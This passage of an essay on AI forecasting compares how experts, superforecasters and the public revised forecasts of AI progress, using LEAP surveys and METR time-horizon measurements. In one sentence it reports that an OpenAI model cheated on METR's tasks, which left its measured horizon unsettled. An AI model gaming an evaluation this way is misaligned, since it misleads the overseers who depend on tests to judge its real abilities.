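The institute publishes the results, so the groups are not completely isolated from each other. The first three surveys came out in November 2025, and any panellist who read them learned the other groups' medians and some of their reasons, which is a weak form of Delphi feedback.

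When LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, panellists saw a current figure of 2%, but a later version of the source paper implied about 4%. Correcting such a baseline before repeating a question would probably shift every group's forecasts, even without any news about AI.

The wording of one early question caused a bigger problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what share of panellists would later choose each as the best description. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of panellists to call it rapid, so the answer doesn't show how likely that person thinks rapid progress is. The institute revised its report after commenters on *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research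 Institute, 2025) raised the problem.

### Nine months of news

The repeated question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels AI might reach by 2040, in summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

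The table shows the average expected level from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The yields are calculated from these averages, with experts and superforecasters as the two sides.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 | −0.56 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 | 1.08 |
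| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 | |

The averages for experts and superforecasters include only the 264 people who answered both times, so dropouts could not have changed them. The gap between the two groups fell 53%, from 0.36 to 0.17.

Both groups raised their forecasts without any debate. The superforecasters' yield was 1.08, which in a debate would look like full concession to the experts. The experts' yield was −0.56 because they started higher, so the measure counts their rise as a move away from the superforecasters. If nine months of news raised everyone's forecasts by 0.20, only 0.19 of the superforecasters' rise remains, which is a yield of 0.53. Without a control group, any debate held over the same nine months would have seemed to produce at least that much yielding.

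The difference between the two groups' changes may be partly due to chance. About 26% of participants moved by more than one level in either direction, which suggests that individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9. If 50 of the 264 participants were superforecasters, each group's rise was about three times its standard error and is probably real, but the superforecasters' extra 0.19 was only about 1.4 times its standard error.

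Events don't always bring groups' forecasts closer together, either. The public hardly changed its forecasts over the same nine months, so its gap with the experts widened from 0.68 to 0.81 and its gap with the superforecasters doubled. Panellists who follow AI closely probably saw much more of the news than the public did.

The level that superforecasters most often rated likeliest also changed, from "technology of the decade" in 2025 (38% of them) to "technology of the century" in 2026 (43%). The share of experts who rated "technology of the century" likeliest rose from 38% to 53%. By 2026 the two groups' average distributions were nearly identical, with experts giving 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined and superforecasters giving 31.5%.

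### Superforecasters now expect some things sooner

Until late 2025, LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed the experts tended to expect more progress. Experts had also expected more AI progress than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The pattern still held in the survey of November and December 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, though some differences were tiny. The experts' median forecast for the capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030 was 92 gigawatts, and the superforecasters' was 86.

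The spring 2026 survey reversed that order on timing. One question used the *80% time horizon*, a measure by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model is expected to complete successfully 80% of the time. It reflects how hard the task is, not how long the model works on it.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
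|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as affordable AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that it existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In 2022, under a different definition, the experts' median date for advanced AI was 14 years earlier than the superforecasters'.

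The reversal applies to forecasts of how soon AI will reach certain abilities. On the Richter scale question, about how much AI will matter by 2040, the experts were still slightly ahead.

Both groups expected a marked slowdown. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching about 3.5 hours by the end of the year meant doubling roughly every seven months. Going from 3.5 to 8 hours by the end of 2028 requires a doubling time of about 20 months, or more than three years if the date is the end of 2030. The experts' two medians are hard to reconcile without a sharp break in the trend, though medians from separate questions don't have to fit together.

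### The forecasts for the end of 2026

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was about twice the baseline panellists had seen, and within half an hour of the median forecasts for the end of 2026.

METR's estimates also depend on how it fits a curve to the results. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives can as much as double the 80% horizon of recent models. If that applies to Mythos Preview, its horizon could have been up to six hours, already well past every group's median for the end of the year.

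Since then, METR has struggled to measure the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans that long. In June 2026 METR declined to give a firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. These appear to be horizons at 50% success, which are several times longer than those at 80%, so they can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts.

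METR (2026) judged the later Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes an outside estimate by converting models' scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's unit. The result is an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026, more than seven times what experts and superforecasters expected by the end of December. That estimate would also mean that AI passed an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2026, two years before the superforecasters' median date and four years before the experts'.

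Naam presents the figure as a sign that benchmarks mislead. Internal data suggest that on real work, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A panellist who doubted that AI would be reliable in practice may therefore have been right. But the panel was forecasting results on METR's benchmark, and its medians for that were almost certainly too low.

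Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same forecasts for the end of 2026, so neither group would have gained much by moving toward the other. On the eight-hour question, experts would have done better to move toward the superforecasters. On AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, it was the superforecasters who would have gained by moving. METR may never publish a figure firm enough to settle the eight-hour question officially.

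An earlier LEAP forecast went out of date even faster. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that this meant 5 problems out of 15, where earlier leading models had each solved one, so a few lucky answers could change the score a lot.

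Specialists with more at stake in the numbers were surprised too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. The best measured model was then at about five hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. A single measurement had changed Cotra's forecast within seven weeks, while months of argument in the 2022 tournament often failed to change participants' forecasts. However, Cotra already believed AI was advancing quickly and was only revising the speed.

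### Forecasts that depend on test results

Two 2025 studies asked people in advance how a particular event would change their forecasts, as the 2023 project on AI risk had done with its cruxes. Neither study picked its panel for opposing views.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that AI would make the computing power effectively available for AI development grow three times as fast. If tests showed AI systems beating human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, both groups would raise their estimates to similar medians of 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought that AI beating humans on the day-long tasks in an existing benchmark would give them little information, partly because many already expected this to happen by 2027.

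The two camps in the 2023 project had mostly stayed far apart after the same exercise. One reason for the better outcome here may be that METR asked about faster progress, which would follow fairly directly from a test showing that AI can do a month of research unaided, whereas human extinction is many steps removed from such a result.

The second study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (July 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

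Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in the spring of 2025. If the experts meant what they said, they should have multiplied their estimate by five at once, without any persuasion from superforecasters. They may not have done so, since the participants in the 2023 project were poor at predicting their own changes of mind.

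### Nuclear war and the economy

The largest of the one-off studies, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), also came from the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%.

The experts' figure is five times the superforecasters'. The ratio for extinction by nuclear war was at least as large in the 2022 tournament, but that tournament had only 12 nuclear specialists, so a few unusual people could have produced it. A similar gap among 110 specialists makes that explanation much less likely. The study can't show whether either group would have changed its forecasts after a debate, and the event is too rare for anyone to score the forecasts soon.

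It is harder to say who the domain expert is on economic questions about AI. An economist knows how electricity and computers affected growth, while an AI engineer has a better idea of what the next models will do. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited economists, AI industry professionals and AI policy professionals as separate groups, alongside superforecasters and the public. A superforecaster who moves toward "the experts" has to choose among these three groups of specialists.

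That choice would have made little difference in LEAP, because economists and computer scientists made similar forecasts. Even the gap between experts and superforecasters was modest on an economic question about the largest technology companies. The median expert expected people with at most a year's experience to make up 7.8% of these companies' new hires in 2040, up from about 7%, while the median superforecaster expected 10%.

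### Events compared with arguments

In the 2022 tournament, the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI-caused extinction narrowed by 52%, measured in percentage points, after four months of discussion, as the experts lowered their forecasts toward the superforecasters'. In LEAP, the gap on AI's importance narrowed by 53% in nine months without discussion, as the superforecasters raised their forecasts toward the experts'. Comparing only how much the gaps narrowed would miss this difference in who moved and suggest that discussion has about the same effect as the passage of time.

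The comparison is loose. The tournament's experts were a convenience sample with many ties to effective altruism, while LEAP recruited prominent people from several fields. The tournament also asked for a probability, while LEAP asked for a level on the Richter scale, so the tournament's log-odds yields have no counterpart in LEAP. On the log-odds scale, the tournament's gap closed by only 18%.

More importantly, the Richter scale counts good and bad effects alike. LEAP's superforecasters seem to have decided that AI will matter more without deciding that it is more dangerous. In the spring of 2026, 69.8% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. They might have changed their forecasts much less on a question about extinction.

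The tournament also took place earlier, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its participants saw few of the public signs of progress that LEAP's panellists saw every month between the two surveys. A debate held in 2026 might shift forecasts more than the 2022 debate did simply because the experts would have more evidence to cite.

LEAP's superforecasters may also have been reacting to their own record. In September 2025, between the two surveys, the institute published results showing that both groups in the 2022 tournament had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Forecasters who learn that their past forecasts were too low have good reason to raise the next ones, even without a debate or new information about AI. That would help explain why the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts.
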